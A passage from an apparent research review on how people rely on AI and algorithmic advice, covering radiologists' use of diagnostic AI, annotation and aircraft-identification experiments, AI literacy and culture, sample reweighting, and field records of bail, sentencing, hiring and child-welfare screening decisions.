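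All the advice was right, so every wrong final diagnosis was a case of underreliance, in which a physician had failed to use good advice. The radiologists were less prone to this, and in the statistical model their odds of a right diagnosis were about 2.2 times those of the other physicians. The threshold only partly explains this difference, because a specialist with a higher P_H has more reason to reject advice. But specialists can also recognise good advice, and all the advice here was good.

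The study found that explanations helped non-specialists, as its title claims, but it did not establish that specialists responded differently. Marks on the X-rays raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the internal and emergency physicians, which was just statistically significant, and by 3.4 points among the radiologists, which was not. The *p*-values imply a margin of error of roughly seven points around the 2.3-point difference between the groups. The radiologists also had little room to improve because they were close to perfect on most cases. On the hardest case, the marks seemed to help them considerably.

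Gaube and colleagues had used the same patient cases in an earlier experiment, published in 2021, with both right and wrong advice. Radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but physicians followed it as much as they followed the same advice from a person. Gaube and colleagues later cited the experiment to show that physicians often fail to dismiss wrong advice, while Gomez and colleagues list it among the studies in which experienced users could tell when to ignore it. These readings are compatible, since radiologists can reject more wrong advice than other physicians and still accept too much, but either citation alone gives a misleading idea of what professionals do.

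The radiologists' ratings dropped without a matching drop in their reliance, which is also a reason for caution about questionnaires. When asked what they think of AI advice, professionals may express a norm of their profession, such as scepticism towards machines, that has little influence on their decisions.

### Radiologists who gave good advice too little weight

The largest of these experiments with professionals found the opposite problem from the mammography study. Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The AI was a real system trained on about 224,000 X-rays, with no planted errors. It reported the probability of each condition, and the radiologists gave their own probabilities and decided whether to recommend treatment or further tests. The researchers judged the AI and the radiologists against the pooled opinion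 of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most would have done better by copying it. Seeing its predictions brought the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's than usual, but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but did harm when it was unsure. Giving radiologists the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their errors by 4%.

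To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines all the evidence correctly. In their model,

log-odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log-odds from the radiologist's own reading),

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that the patient has the condition divided by the chance that they do not. For an ideal reader *b* and *d* both equal 1. The researchers estimated *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.87, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

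Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 30% chance that a patient has a condition, and the AI's prediction is nine times as common among patients who have it as among those who do not. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the chance should rise to 79%. The estimated weights, without the model's constant term, imply that the radiologist would report 46%.

The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both rested largely on the same X-ray. If the same shadow influenced both, they counted it twice. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, whereas an ideal reader would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that this double counting accounts for the harm, because giving the AI too little weight would by itself only have reduced its benefits.

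They define "automation bias" as giving the AI more weight than one's own information, and found the reverse, which they call automation neglect. The mammography experiment measured how readers respond when a suggestion is wrong. Both findings can be true of the same people. A radiologist who moves only part of the way towards good advice will also move part of the way towards bad advice, and on a scale with a few categories a partial move may be enough to put the rating in the wrong one.

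The AI's output in the mammography experiment also included a category that readers could copy, and its first ten answers were correct. Agarwal and colleagues instead showed participants fifty examples of the AI's output next to the X-rays and explained how it had performed in earlier research. About 60% of their participants had used AI tools in radiology before. Any of these differences could explain why one group of radiologists seems to trust AI too much and the other too little.

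Experience made less difference in this larger sample. In a later analysis of the same data, Yu and colleagues found that neither the radiologists' characteristics nor their accuracy without AI predicted how much the AI would help or harm them. This does not necessarily contradict the mammography and brain-scan experiments, because those tested responses to planted errors and this analysis measured the AI's overall effect. But it weakens the assumption that a few measures of seniority will identify the professionals who use AI well.

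Other professionals have also gained little from good advice. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 showed no statistically significant improvement in diagnosing written cases over physicians with conventional resources, even though the model did well alone. A later trial on patient care found a modest improvement.

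### Whether a bonus changed the radiologists' behaviour

Agarwal and colleagues also tested payment, which makes their experiment useful for separating the effects of pay from those of profession. They paid teleradiology companies between $7.50 and $13 per reading, and the companies paid the radiologists a piece rate. Some radiologists, chosen at random, could also win $120, and a proper scoring rule gave them a better chance of winning if their probabilities were more accurate.

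The bonus had no detectable effect on accuracy (joint test, *p* = 0.95) or on the time spent on each patient (*p* = 0.37). Radiologists with the bonus moved somewhat closer to the AI's predictions. Without the bonus, seeing the AI's prediction reduced the average distance from it by 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the bonus reduced it by a further 0.021. When the radiologists also had the clinical history, the bonus reduced it by only 0.011. This shift may be noise (joint test, *p* = 0.17), but it is in the same direction as the effect of performance pay on the apartment estimates.

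This is weak evidence that professionals do not respond to money, because the bonus was small for them. The researchers set the bonus so that about 30% of pilot participants would have won it, which makes it worth $36 on average. The companies received between $450 and $780 for the 60 patients in the most common version of the experiment, so the bonus added well under a tenth. The maze experiment, by comparison, raised the reward for a right answer fifty-fold.

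Another 33 radiologists, employed by a hospital system in Vietnam, took part without payment. Agarwal and colleagues describe their performance as very close to that of the paid radiologists, and their probabilities were about as far from the specialists' pooled opinion as the paid radiologists' were. But their decisions about treatment or further tests were right in 62% of cases, compared with 74% and 79% in the two paid groups. They recommended action more often, in 40% of cases compared with 27% and 23%, which probably explains some of the gap. The gap cannot be attributed to payment, because the unpaid radiologists also differed in country, employer and the order in which they saw the cases.

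### Comparing participants within a study and across papers

None of these experiments with professionals gave the same cases to crowdworkers. They support narrower comparisons.

| Experiment | Participants | Errors in the advice | Comparison on the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 wrong, after ten right ones | Levels of experience |
| Aneurysm scans | Nine readers | False alarms on some scans | Levels of experience, with and without AI |
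| Gaube and colleagues, 2023 | Radiologists and other physicians | None | Specialists and non-specialists |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 227 radiologists | The AI's own errors | With and without AI, with and without a bonus |
| Skitka, and Mosier and colleagues | Undergraduates and airline pilots | Automated instructions or alerts that other instruments contradicted | None between the two groups in these experiments |

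Experiments on cockpit automation show why it is hard to compare participants across papers. Skitka's undergraduates did simplified flying tasks, while Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a flight simulator. A difference in error rates between the two groups would not show the effect of flying experience, because the task, the equipment and the number of chances to make a mistake also differed. The different effects of accountability on pilots and students are hard to interpret for the same reason.

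The same problem affects comparisons between the mammography readers and crowdworkers. Very experienced radiologists got 45.5% of mammograms right when the advice was wrong. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers choosing medicines for imaginary aliens without time pressure accepted 41% of bad recommendations shown with the question. The rates reflect how easy the advice was to check at least as much as who received it. The crowdworkers could find the best medicine by checking a list of rules, while no rule identifies a cancer with certainty, so the rates don't show that crowdworkers resist bad advice about as well as senior radiologists.

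Cost helps explain why direct comparisons are rare. In the most common version of the radiology experiment, 159 people each read 60 patients' cases at about $10 a reading, which cost roughly $95,000 for the readings alone. Because of such costs, Agarwal and colleagues had each radiologist work under several conditions, which removes differences between people from the comparison. This design can't be used to compare crowdworkers with radiologists, because nobody can be assigned to both professions.

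An experiment has to be large to show that an interface affects crowdworkers and professionals differently, even if it includes both. Suppose the interface reduces overreliance by 10 percentage points among crowdworkers and by 5 among professionals. With equal numbers in every group, the standard error of the difference between the two effects is about 1.4 times that of either effect alone. Detecting a difference of 5 points as reliably as an effect of 10 points would then take about eight times as many people per group. Two small studies that find different effects in different populations are therefore weak evidence that the populations differ.

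### The stakes that experts leave at work

Agarwal and colleagues told the radiologists that the X-rays belonged to past patients, so a missed diagnosis could not harm anyone. A piece rate also pays the same for careful and careless readings, so the threshold model predicts that radiologists with no other motive would accept every AI prediction.

Radiologists took about 4% longer per patient when they saw the AI's predictions, whereas crowdworkers who treated imaginary aliens worked faster with advice. The radiologists' habits, professional pride or wish to keep working for the company may have partly made up for the missing stakes.

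The participants' accuracy without AI supports this view. The hospital radiologists who first read the same X-rays, when patients' care depended on the readings, disagreed with the pooled specialist opinion on 19.4% of the main diagnoses. The participants disagreed with it at the same rate, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. On a wider set of conditions, the participants' error rate was about two percentage points higher than the original radiologists' if ambiguous hospital reports counted as negative, and no higher if they counted as positive. So the experiment seems to have reproduced the usual quality of unaided work fairly well.

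However, the match covers only readings without AI. A radiologist may read X-rays as carefully in a test as in a hospital and still treat a computer's suggestion differently, because at work a wrong decision to overrule or follow it can lead to a complaint or a lawsuit. Comparing reliance on an AI in a test with reliance on the same AI at work requires workplace records.

Professionals also have their own views about which errors matter most. Agarwal and colleagues used radiologists' probabilities and recommendations to estimate how each of them weighed a false alarm against a missed condition. The median radiologist treated a false alarm as about half as bad as a missed condition, which means recommending action once the chance of a condition exceeds about 33%. This threshold was 21% or lower for a quarter of the radiologists and 56% or higher for another quarter. If the AI persuades two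 radiologists that the chance is 40%, one may order further tests and the other may not, although both have relied on it equally.

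## AI literacy, attitudes to AI and culture

People with the same job, skill and pay can respond differently to an AI system's advice. They may differ in how much they know about AI, whether they like it, or whether they expect machines in general to work. Researchers usually measure these differences with questionnaires, which cover several distinct concepts with similar names.

### Knowledge, attitude and trust

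| Concept | Meaning | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | Knowledge of what AI systems do, how they fail and how to judge their output | Self-ratings or a quiz |
| Attitude to AI | How favourably a person views AI in general | Agreement with statements such as "Artificial intelligence is exciting" |
| General readiness to trust automation | How much a person expects to trust automated systems before using them | A questionnaire at the start of the study |
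| Trust in a particular aid | How much a person expects this aid to be right and helpful | A questionnaire after using the aid, often repeated |

AI literacy, attitudes to AI and trust in a particular system can differ within one person. For example, a software engineer may know well how language models fail, dislike the AI industry and still trust her spam filter. In the acceptance threshold, these three factors and culture mainly affect how accurate people believe the advice to be (P_AI). Literacy can also reduce the effort of checking if it tells people where to expect errors.

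*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) uses Long and Magerko's broader definition of AI literacy, which also includes the ability to communicate and work effectively with AI.

### Self-rated and tested literacy

Most literacy scales ask people to rate themselves. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) gave 121 participants eight items on a scale from 1 to 7, such as whether they can use AI products skilfully in their daily work and whether they always follow ethical principles when using them. Another item asked how often they use products like ChatGPT. Someone who uses a chatbot every day and rates themselves favourably can therefore get a high score without knowing how the chatbot fails.

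The only negatively worded item, about never being alert to privacy problems, correlated only weakly with the other seven (0.19), and 12% of participants strongly agreed with it. People often misread or skim negated statements, so the researchers dropped the item. Participants averaged 5.17 on the remaining seven, well above the midpoint of 4.

A quiz can give a very different picture of AI knowledge than self-ratings do. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults two factual questions about AI, and only 25 people got both right. The quiz and self-rating samples are not comparable, but the contrast shows why a study should not treat a high self-rating as evidence of knowledge. A quiz that almost everyone fails is not much better, because it can't distinguish people who know a little from people who know nothing.

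Self-ratings are still useful alongside a quiz because only comparing the two can show overconfidence, as when a person rates their knowledge at 6 out of 7 but answers every question wrong.

### Sceptics and enthusiasts in an annotation task

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied how overreliance varies with people's attitudes to AI. They asked 2,784 Prolific workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each screen showed a table from a report and a suggested value, which participants marked as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

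Everyone saw the same ten tables, and the researchers varied three things at random:

- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Some participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to reject it.
- Half of the participants could win an extra £0.75, on top of a £1.95 fee, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Beck and colleagues measured performance on the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right. They reported undercorrection, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted (the same as the overreliance rate), and overcorrection, the share of right suggestions that people rejected.

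The quality of the first three suggestions made no clear difference to later answers, and the bonus did not improve accuracy. With about 1,400 people in each group, an improvement of three or four percentage points would very likely have shown up. Beck and colleagues note that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, since only one participant in ten could win it.

Having to enter the correct value made people reject fewer suggestions, both right and wrong, as the effort model predicts. Their accuracy was slightly higher in a simple comparison, at 68% against 66%, but the regression analysis found no difference.

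Beck and colleagues describe attitude to AI as the strongest predictor of performance in their annotation task. A week before the task, 3,187 people answered six questions about AI and automation, and 1,230 of them later did the annotation. Those with less favourable attitudes accepted fewer wrong AI suggestions and were more accurate, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent.

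The sceptics' advantage depends partly on the design, because most of the scored suggestions were wrong. Rejecting every suggestion would have given 57% accuracy, and accepting every one 43%. The sceptics also tended to reject more right suggestions, but this error lowers accuracy less when fewer suggestions are right. Suppose sceptics accept 35% of wrong suggestions and reject 25% of right ones, while enthusiasts accept 45% and reject 15%. Sceptics would then be about 69% accurate in this design and enthusiasts about 68%, but both would be 70% accurate if half the suggestions were right.

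| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Sceptics' accuracy | Enthusiasts' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in 7, as in the experiment | 69% | 68% |
| 1 in 10 | 74% | 82% |

In this example, the sceptics always overrely less, but they get fewer answers right when the AI system is good. If an employer hired only sceptics to check such a system, the sceptics would catch more of its errors but also introduce more new ones.

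Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it is unclear whether the sceptics were also better at reading the tables. Participants caught 82% of misspelt figures, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as company emissions. Greater skill would lower the sceptics' overreliance rate even if they deferred to the AI as much as other participants did.

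### AI background in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn predicted that reliance on AI would first rise and then fall as people learned more about it. They expected beginners with a little knowledge to be the most likely to overestimate AI, and related this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate themselves.

They tested the idea with adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then saw a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. One condition in nine had no recommendation.

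The researchers combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index of AI background. They based knowledge on the quiz, familiarity on how people had heard about AI, and experience on programming and the use of applications that people recognised as AI. The table gives the predicted share of cases in which people switched their answer after advice from the algorithm.

| Measure | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
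|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

These figures count switches to both right and wrong advice, so they do not measure overreliance. A fall from 25% to 16% could mean that well-informed people resisted more bad advice or ignored more good advice.

The evidence for the fall is also thin. For the combined index *x*, which runs from 0 to 1, the fitted model is

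log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289*x* − 1.547*x*².

This curve peaks at *x* = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547) ≈ 0.42, but three-quarters of the scores were below about 0.31, so for most people the model predicts more switching with more AI background. The 16% is the prediction for a score of 1, which nobody reached. At the highest recorded score, 0.86, the model predicts about 19%, almost the same as at zero. The unadjusted averages peak at a lower score, near the typical one, so the turning point depends on the analysis.

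Among people who had done badly in five practice rounds, the share of switches that replaced a wrong answer with a right one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This suggests that people with more AI background were better at choosing when to switch, though the result covers only part of the sample.

Horowitz and Kahn did not compare participants' estimates of their own AI knowledge with their quiz results, so the experiment does not test whether a little knowledge makes people overconfident. They also asked about AI after the aircraft task, so participants who had just received several wrong recommendations may have reported less trust in AI. Beck and colleagues avoided this problem by asking a week before their task.

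### Cadets with more AI training

Three years later, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, which teaches all its students about AI. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

| | General public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| AI background index | 0.25 | 0.41 |
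| Attitude score (higher is more favourable) | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Right answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Predicted chance of switching to wrong AI advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as non-cadets. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain this, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Their regression gives little support to the explanation based on AI exposure, because neither AI background nor attitude to AI predicted who followed wrong advice after controlling for cadet status.

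The groups also differed in their accuracy on the practice questions. The public got 52% right, where guessing gives 50%, although these rounds had no time limit and provided feedback. Many may not have understood the task or may have been clicking through it. Someone who answers at random before and after seeing the AI's recommendation will often switch to the recommended answer by chance, without trusting the AI.

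Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups were equally reluctant to take good advice, classing 45% of the public's responses and 44% of the cadets' as "algorithm aversion". Those percentages appear to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice, and who therefore had no reason to switch and showed no aversion to the algorithm. The public made about 1,560 easy judgments with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9), and the percentages are based on a total of 1,592, so the researchers are very unlikely to have excluded cases of agreement.

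Average attitude scores can also hide differences in the beliefs most relevant to reliance. The cadets were more excited about AI than the public and more likely to see beneficial uses for it. But on whether AI is more accurate than people, more cadets disagreed than agreed, by 7 percentage points, while more of the public agreed than disagreed, by 27 points. Of these beliefs, the one about accuracy should most directly influence whether someone accepts a recommendation.

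The cadet study and the annotation study had different results on whether attitude matters, possibly because of when participants saw the AI's answer. Beck and colleagues showed the AI's figure with the question, so a person who liked AI could approve it. The aircraft task required participants to answer first, which may have left less room for a general attitude to influence the decision.

### What teaching AI literacy could change

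*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes educating users as one way to reduce overreliance. For example, people often don't know that a language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. The paper also recommends plain summaries of a model's performance, because technical benchmark scores mean little to most users.

Whether such lessons reduce overreliance depends on how much people gain by applying them. The person in the threshold example gets 80% of cases right alone, at an effort cost of 2 pence. The AI is right 70% of the time, but this person believes it is right 90% of the time and accepts all its advice. If a lesson corrects that belief and a right answer pays 50 pence, the person will start solving cases, because the threshold is 0.76. If a right answer pays 6 pence, the threshold is 0.47, and the person will keep accepting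 the advice even after the lesson.

A lesson can also make people too sceptical. If the AI is right 90% of the time but the lesson convinces this person that it is right only 70% of the time, they will solve cases themselves at the higher rate of pay and earn 38 pence per case after effort, instead of 45. People who know that AI makes mistakes still don't know which answers are wrong, so a good lesson has to teach them where errors are likely or how to check for them quickly.

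*Four Types of LLM Reliance* predicts that literacy will redirect students' use of AI towards checking and evaluation rather than reduce it. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) provides some evidence that teaching can do this. It reports that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school students worked with a language model on a science task, at least in the short term. It also recommends measuring what students do as well as what they report, since students who question explanations elsewhere may not question a chatbot's fluent answer. The evidence for adults is less clear, partly because the trial of AI-trained physicians had no untrained comparison group.

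### Trust and overreliance in three countries

Most experiments on automation have used Western participants. Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation*, tested 120 students at each of three universities, in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey.

The students supervised five simulated drones and decided whether to attack possible targets. Software marked suspected targets and used colours to show its confidence level. Before deciding, students could click "check" and wait three seconds for a clearer picture. The software was right about 80% of the time for half the students and 60% for the others. Everyone answered a questionnaire about automation in general before the task and another about this software after each session.

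| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trust in automation, from 1 to 5 | 3.69 | 3.48 | 3.26 |
| Cases in which students checked the picture | 48% | 51% | 42% |
| Right decisions about targets | 82% | 80% | 76% |
| Over-reliance after the software's first error | 33% | 34% | 45% |

Overreliance here means the share of decisions that were wrong and followed the software. The Turkish students reported the least trust in automation but had the highest rate of overreliance, so using the questionnaire to predict overreliance would have ranked the three groups wrongly. Trust ratings may still predict reliance among individuals within a country, but the comparison between countries is a clear reason not to use them as a substitute for measuring behaviour.

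Chien and colleagues based their predictions on theories of national culture. They classed Turkey as an "honour" culture, where people trust slowly and watch for betrayal, and expected the Turkish students to check more than the American ones, but the Turkish students checked less. Chien and colleagues nevertheless describe their results as largely in agreement with their hypotheses.

The level of trust varied across countries, but students in every country trusted the software more in the high-reliability condition. A heavier workload raised trust ratings among the Taiwanese and Turkish students but did not change the Americans' ratings.

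### Country, language, platform and pay

A difference between samples from three countries is not necessarily cultural. With one university per country, the comparison cannot separate the effect of Turkish culture from the effect of a particular Turkish university. Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2020) acknowledge this problem in *Influence of culture, transparency, trust, and degree of automation on automation use*, a related experiment with groups of the same size. The student groups may differ in computer skills or experience with automated systems for reasons unrelated to national culture. Weaker computer skills would be enough to explain both fewer checks and more errors.

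Translation can also produce differences in reliance. Chien and colleagues told students that the software was fairly, but not perfectly, reliable. If the translation of "fairly" sounds stronger in one language, its readers will reasonably rely more on the software. Researchers can test whether translated questionnaires work in the same way, as *Cross-Country Validation of a Cultural Scale in Measuring Trust in Automation* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2015) did with American, German, Taiwanese and Turkish samples. However, a sound questionnaire does not guarantee that the task instructions mean the same in every language.

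Recruitment often differs between countries too. In the nine-country aircraft experiment, one company ran the survey in the United States and Russia and another ran it elsewhere. The samples in China and Russia represented only urban adults. Horowitz and Kahn allowed for a different average level of switching in each country, which keeps such differences out of their estimates for AI background but doesn't explain them.

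Equal pay can also create unequal incentives. In the earlier example, a check takes 40 seconds, a right answer earns 50 cents, and the advice is wrong 10% of the time, so checking earns an extra 5 cents on average. Those 40 seconds are worth 10 cents to someone whose time is worth $9 an hour, but only about 3 cents to someone whose time is worth $3 an hour. If both respond to money, only the second person will check. A researcher who paid the same amount in a rich and a poor country might report that people in the poor country trust AI less.

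People within a country also vary in how much they trust automation. Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2016), in *Relation between trust attitudes towards automation*, found that individual differences significantly affected this trust across American, Turkish and Taiwanese samples. A country's average is therefore a poor guide to any one employee's trust.

### Reweighting a sample to match a workforce

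If researchers know how overreliance varies with attitude, they can adjust a result from one group of people to predict the result in another. The method is called reweighting. They measure the rate in each subgroup and average the rates using the subgroup's share of the target population:

predicted rate = sum of (share of subgroup in the workforce × overreliance rate of subgroup).

Suppose sceptics accept 25% of wrong advice and other people accept 45%. Sceptics make up 20% of an online participant pool and 50% of a hospital's staff.

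| | Overreliance rate | Share of the pool | Share of the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 25% | 20% | 50% |
| Others | 45% | 80% | 50% |
| Overall rate | | 41% | 35% |

The overreliance rate is 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 45 = 41% in the pool and 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 45 = 35% in the workforce, so the unadjusted pool figure would overestimate the workforce's rate by six percentage points.

The same calculation applies to the effect of a design change. If a new interface reduces overreliance by 2 points among sceptics and 12 among others, the average reduction is 10 points in the pool and 7 in the workforce.

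Reweighting assumes that sceptics behave the same way in the pool as on the staff, and that everyone else does too. Higher stakes could break this assumption. If the staff check more carefully because patients are at risk, their rates might be 20% for sceptics and 30% for others, making the true overall rate 25%. The pool's rate would then be 16 points too high, and reweighting would correct only six of those points. Stakes could also affect the groups unequally, for example if enthusiasts started checking while sceptics, who already checked, changed very little.

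Reweighting also makes estimates less precise. If a sample of 200 has 40 sceptics and the target population is half sceptics, each sceptic has to count 2.5 times and everyone else 0.625 times. The result is about as precise as one from an evenly weighted sample of 128 people.

Researchers can reweight a sample only by traits they have measured in both the sample and the workforce. Age and sex are easy to measure, but in the annotation experiment, attitude to AI predicted performance even after adjusting for them. A sample can therefore match the workforce exactly in age and sex and still contain too many AI enthusiasts. Reweighting also can't make up for a group that is missing from the sample altogether, such as people with years of experience using the aid.

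### Changing pools and volunteers

Participant pools change as AI use spreads, so an overreliance rate can go out of date even if the task stays the same. If the share of sceptics in the example falls from 40% to 20%, the pool's overreliance rate rises from 37% to 41% without anyone changing their behaviour. People who use AI every day may also learn where it fails, which would lower the rate.

In the cadet study, the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues concede that some of the cadets' greater AI background reflects this change, but they argue that the average person's knowledge of AI remains at an early stage. They also point out that identifying aircraft requires no such knowledge. That justifies comparing the two groups' skill at the task, but not their reliance on an "AI algorithm", a phrase that may have meant something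 different to people in 2022.

People who choose to take part may also differ from those who don't. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 completed the study, for a tiny amount of course credit. Beck and colleagues recruited respondents to their attitude survey to match US adults in age, sex and ethnicity, but only 39% returned for the annotation task. They filled the remaining places with other Prolific workers, who accepted wrong suggestions about as often as the more AI-friendly half of the survey group. This suggests that ordinary recruitment on the platform may produce a sample relatively favourable to AI, although the researchers did not measure those workers' attitudes.

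A study's advertisement could have a similar effect. Suppose that half of a platform's members are sceptical of AI. If a study invites people to "work with an AI assistant", and 10% of the sceptics and 40% of the other members sign up, only 20% of the participants will be sceptics. Reweighting could restore their share to 50%. But the sceptics who sign up are probably the mildest ones, and the adjusted rate of overreliance would still be too high if the sceptics who don't sign up would accept less of the assistant's advice.

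## Reliance on AI aids in real use compared with the laboratory

Reweighting can correct a result for who took part in an experiment, but people at work also decide under different conditions. The claim that laboratory experiments predict behaviour at work can mean three things:

- Level: people accept wrong advice about as often at work as in the experiment.
- Direction: a change that raises or lowers reliance in the experiment does the same at work.
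- Ranking: the interface or person that does best in the experiment also does best at work.

Each claim can be true or false separately. Suppose an experiment and a workplace produce these overreliance rates.

| Interface | Experiment | Work |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 15% |
| B | 30% | 10% |
| C | 25% | 12% |

Replacing A with B or C reduces overreliance both in the experiment and at work, so the direction of those effects transfers. The level and the ranking do not transfer, since the rates at work are less than half as high and the best option is C in the experiment but B at work.

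### Bail judges and risk scores

Experimenters know which advice is wrong because they planted the errors. Records of real decisions usually contain the aid's recommendation and the person's choice, but not what would have happened if the person had chosen differently. Researchers who use such records need another way to decide whether overriding the aid was a mistake.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail decisions by 62 judges in a large US city between 2016 and 2020. Software scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges detained 12% of the defendants the software recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. Overall, they overrode 18% of its recommendations.

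A judge who releases more people than the software recommends may simply be more lenient. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. If a judge releases 83 of every 100 defendants, the comparison group is the 83 with the lowest risk scores. The measure is

misconduct among the defendants the judge released − misconduct among the defendants the algorithm would have released.

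A positive difference means that the judge predicted misconduct less well than the algorithm did.

Some defendants in the comparison group stayed in jail, where they could not miss a court date or commit a new crime outside. Depending on what one assumes these defendants would have done if released, between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. To narrow this range, the researchers used the fact that the court assigned judges to cases almost at random. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain risk score, one judge releases 80% and 14% of those released commit misconduct, while another releases 90% and 15% of those released do. Both judges see similar defendants, so extending the line to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimated misconduct rate of 16% for all defendants below that score, including those who were jailed.

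By this method, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, including nearly 70% who did no better than if they had overridden it at random, while the other 10% did better than the algorithm. Extending the line in other ways gave similar results, and Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% figure in the journal version of the paper.

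These figures measure the net effect of overriding the software, so they are little help in estimating how often judges followed a bad recommendation. A bad recommendation is also hard to define here. If the software recommends releasing 100 people who each have a 15% risk of misconduct, about 15 will commit it even if every score is accurate. Their misconduct does not make the recommendation a mistake, so bail records have no direct equivalent of the overreliance rate.

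### Judges who pursue another goal

The law directed the bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Sentencing judges have more goals, which makes their overrides harder to evaluate. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied felony sentencing in Virginia, where courts introduced risk scores in the early 2000s. The state's guidelines recommended an alternative to prison or jail for nonviolent offenders with low scores.

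Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just below the cut-off for this recommendation with offenders just above it. The two groups had nearly the same risk, but those who received the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation therefore influenced judges, although they followed it in fewer than half of cases. Reoffending did not clearly fall after the courts introduced the risk scores, and judges seemed to use them less over time.

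If the only aim is to reduce reoffending, the judges appear to have relied on the scores too little. But many of their departures from the scores reflected the leniency towards young defendants that Lurie and Mulligan cite. Courts have traditionally considered young people less culpable. After judges began receiving the scores, the chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the increase would have been 15 points if the judges had always followed the recommendations. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for young people. Whether the judges made a mistake depends on how one weighs these two effects.

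### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found a similar pattern at 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs. An online test rated applicants green (the best), yellow or red, and managers could use the rating as they liked.

For each person a manager hired, Hoffman and colleagues counted one exception for every better-rated applicant for the same job who went unhired. They divided the total by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made. If ten green, five yellow and five red applicants compete for five jobs, and a manager hires three greens and two yellows, each yellow hire passes over seven greens, which makes 14 exceptions. The maximum is 75, because a manager who hired all five reds would pass over 15 better-rated people each time. The exception rate is therefore 14/75, or 19%. The average across the firms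 was 22%.

The researchers judged the exceptions by how long the new workers stayed, which matters in these jobs because workers receive several weeks of paid training and half leave within 99 days. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time. These managers did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for higher productivity, since exceptions were not associated with higher output in the firms that recorded it hourly.

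A manager could also have a high exception rate because green applicants turned down job offers, which the data do not record. To address this and similar problems, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a red applicant stayed about 14% longer than the red applicant, and yellows passed over for a red applicant stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow applicant stayed 4% longer, but that difference could be due to chance. If managers had made exceptions because they knew something the test missed, the people they chose first should have stayed longer.

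### Call screeners who saw the wrong scores

The closest equivalent to a planted error in these records came from a software fault. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from government records about the family. If the part of the score that predicts a child's removal from home is 18 or higher, the system labels the investigation mandatory, although a supervisor can approve a decision not to investigate.

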